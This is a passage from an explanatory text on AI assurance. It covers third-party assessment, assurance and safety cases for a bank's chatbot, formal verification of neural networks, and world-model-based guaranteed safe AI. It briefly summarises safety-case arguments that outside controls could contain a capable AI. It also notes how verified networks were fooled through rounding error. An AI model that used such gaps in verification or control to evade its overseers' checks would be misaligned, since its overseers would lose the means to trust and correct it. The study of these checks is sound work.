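The table's claims about detection are expectations, not measured results. Researchers could test them by planting known faults in a company's records, with its consent, and counting the faults that auditors find at each level. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain work from the proposal. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important risks or protect AI companies more than people.

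### A prototype based on interviews

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, 2026) designed a process for examining both how an organisation built a system and how well the system works. They use "audit" for a check of outcomes and "assurance" for a wider review that also covers how the system was built. The IAASB uses these terms differently.

The assessor first works out who leads, designs, develops, deploys and uses the system, and whom it affects. The assessor then interviews these people and collects data, code and documents. A scoring grid covers every stage from the business case to monitoring, and rates both process and outcome on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The system finally gets one of four grades:

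1. The assessor had too little access to judge it.
2. It falls short of baseline expectations.
3. It meets the baseline but lacks evidence of best practice.
4. It meets best practice.

Kim and colleagues tried the process on two tools. They interviewed four employees about a large company's tool for labelling business documents, and seven people about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also asked six experts for their views. The interviews revealed that the company had built its tool partly to show that it was doing something with AI. It had not properly consulted the intended users, and it never put the tool into service. An accuracy test would not have uncovered this.

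The pilots collected no data on how well either system performed, so they cannot show whether the process distinguishes accurate systems from inaccurate ones. A record like the bank's could supply that data. Getting companies to take part may be harder, since one expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

### An assurance case for the fee assistant

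An *assurance case* is an argument that breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and links each to evidence. Engineers call an assurance case about safety a *safety case*. The UK has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, following the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. The operator writes the case and is responsible for it, and a regulator or independent reviewer may challenge it.

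The bank's top claim could be that this version of the assistant is acceptable for answering personal customers' fee questions in English until 9 September 2026, six months after the test. The table sets out a small case for that claim.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Main assumption | Does the test record support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. At launch, at most 1% of fee answers are wrong | Two wrong in 628, with an upper bound of 0.999% | The draw and marking were sound, and customers still ask similar questions | Yes |
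| B. Customers get the version the team tested | Release log and comparison of replies | The provider has not made a change that these checks miss | Partly; it identifies the tested version |
| C. The bank will notice and act if accuracy falls | Weekly marking of 400 live answers, with an agreed alarm level | Staff keep up with the marking | Only as a baseline |
| D. The assistant cannot reveal another customer's details | Inspection of the database's access controls | The controls cover every route to the data | No |
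| E. The bank finds and refunds customers who lose money through wrong answers | A trial of the refund procedure | The bank can trace the affected customers | No |

The argument is that subclaims A and B establish accuracy at launch, C deals with later changes, and D and E limit the harm from particular failures. A reviewer can challenge an assumption, the evidence for a subclaim, or the step from the five subclaims to the top claim.

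For example, the foreign-cash fault from the March test could push the overall error rate above 1% in summer, even though subclaim A was true at launch. Weekly marking might not detect the rise until many customers had received the wrong fee. The bank should correct the fault before summer and test the new version, or end the claim in May.

Small doubts also add up. If a reviewer thinks each of the five subclaims is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true could be as low as 75%. A strong test result for A does not reduce the doubt about D.

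*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar cases for much more capable AI. It describes four kinds of argument a developer might use: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the system would behave well even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. Test records bear most directly on the first, but only if the tests reveal what the system can really do.

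### Confirmation bias and other criticisms

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) identifies this confirmation bias as a central weakness of safety cases and argues that engineers should try to show how a system could be unsafe.

A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its operators had a safety case, but the official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found in 2009 that the case had missed serious dangers. Many people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork. A bank could make the same mistake if it wrote its case after deciding to launch.

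One reply is to make doubts part of the case. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes that those writing a case search for *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim or an inference might be wrong, and record how they resolved each one. The foreign-cash fault is a defeater. The bank could also pay an outside reviewer to look for flaws in the case, and require an answer to every objection before launch.

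These measures address the problem Leveson describes, but they depend on reviewers who have enough time, knowledge and authority. There is little controlled evidence on how much they help. Supporters can also argue that the alternatives have the same weakness, since a team can fill in a checklist just as uncritically. They can add that a written argument at least gives critics something specific to challenge.

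### A proof for every input

*Formal verification* is mathematical proof that a model of a system has a precisely stated property. Suppose the bank uses a small neural network to read handwritten digits on cheques. Let f(x) be the digit it reads in image x. The bank might want to prove, for one particular image x:

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than two brightness levels

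A proof can show that if the network classifies the original image as a 7, no change within the allowed size will make it classify the image as a 1. If each of an image's 784 pixels can take up to five values, the image has up to 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, variations. If a tester tries a million of these at random and finds no error, the 95% upper bound on the share that fail is about three in a million. That share could still contain an enormous number of images, and a forger needs only one of them.

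A simple verifier works with ranges instead of single values. Suppose one unit in the network calculates 2a − b and replaces a negative result with zero. If a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must be between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier calculates ranges like this for every layer. If the lowest possible score for 7 is higher than the highest possible score for every other digit, the property holds.

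If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the ranges may include combinations that no real image produces. The verifier can then consider two cases separately, one where a unit's result is negative and one where it is positive. With 300 units there could be up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these cases, so practical methods must rule out most of them without checking each one.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. Later methods handle much larger image networks. An annual verification competition in 2022 included one with 138 million parameters, although the easiest properties allowed only a single pixel to change. Network size alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a proof will be, because proofs also become harder as the permitted changes to the input grow.

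Sampling can extend some guarantees to larger networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of an image and take the network's most common answer. They calculate a confidence bound on how often that answer wins, using the same exact method as the bank. They then convert the bound into a distance within which no change to the image can alter the result. The guarantee covers every input within that distance, but it has a small stated chance of being wrong because it rests on a sample.

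Verifiers are most useful for properties that engineers can state as exact conditions on inputs and outputs. For example, a small change to the input must never alter a classification, or a higher income must never lower a credit score. The bank's main criterion does not fit this form because nobody can list every way of asking about an overdraft or define exactly which replies would mislead a customer.

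Language models are also much harder to analyse than small classifiers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracy rates for small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, on the task of finding the largest of a few numbers. Verification methods have probably improved since, but a model that answers customers in ordinary language is far larger and has a much broader task.

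The bank could more easily verify the conventional software around the model, for example by trying to prove that the database never returns another customer's records. As a precedent, researchers proved in 2009 that the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in seL4, the core of an operating system, matched a formal specification, assuming that the hardware, the compiler and some low-level code worked correctly.

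The assumptions behind a formal proof can fail. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) found images that fooled networks a verifier had declared safe. The verifier did not fully account for how computers round numbers. Software can check the steps of a proof, but engineers are still responsible for proving the right property of the right system. Ordinary tests help because they run the real system on real inputs, and a single failure within the range covered by the proof would show that something was wrong.

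### Guaranteed safe AI and its world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems that act in the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

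Suppose the bank turned the assistant into an agent that issues refunds. The world model would describe accounts, charges and payments, and the specification could forbid any refund larger than the original charge. A verifier could check each proposed refund and block any that broke this rule. The bank would not need to understand why the language model proposed a refund.

Critics object that the proof depends on the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the world, and that nobody has sufficiently accurate models of complicated things such as human bodies and societies. The problem can arise even in a bank. A refund of the right size could satisfy the specification and still go to a thief who has taken over a customer's account, because the model treats whoever has logged in as the customer.

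A world model can allow for uncertainty by covering a range of possible events instead of predicting one. Engineers can also compare its predictions with what happens and stop the system when they diverge. These replies are fairly convincing for claims about account balances, which follow rules that people wrote. They are much weaker for a claim that an AI system will never help anyone cause serious harm, because the world model would have to represent how people might use the system's answers.

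The table compares a test record with each form of assurance.

| Form | What it claims | Who answers for it | Main evidence | What a test record adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test record | One version met a criterion on a sample of stated questions | The organisation that ran the test | Outputs, marks and statistical analysis | – | An independent conclusion, and evidence about other risks and later changes |
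| Assurance engagement | A stated claim is materially correct, or nothing suggests otherwise | The practitioner, for the conclusion; the bank, for the claim | Re-performance, inspection, interviews and checks on controls | A testable criterion and results to check | Certainty, and evidence about events after the report |
| Certification | An organisation or product meets published requirements | The certifier, for its decision; the holder, for continued compliance | Audits of processes or tests of the product | Evidence that testing takes place, or that the product meets a limit | System performance, if the certificate covers only management; later versions, if it covers a product |
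| Assurance case | A system is acceptable for a stated use and setting | The organisation that makes the case | An argument linking tests, inspections, procedures and assumptions | Support for particular subclaims | Proof that the argument has considered every important danger |
| Formal verification | A model of the system has a property for every input in a defined set | The engineers who chose the model and property | A mathematical proof | A check of the real system against the model's assumptions | Properties nobody can state exactly, and events outside the model |
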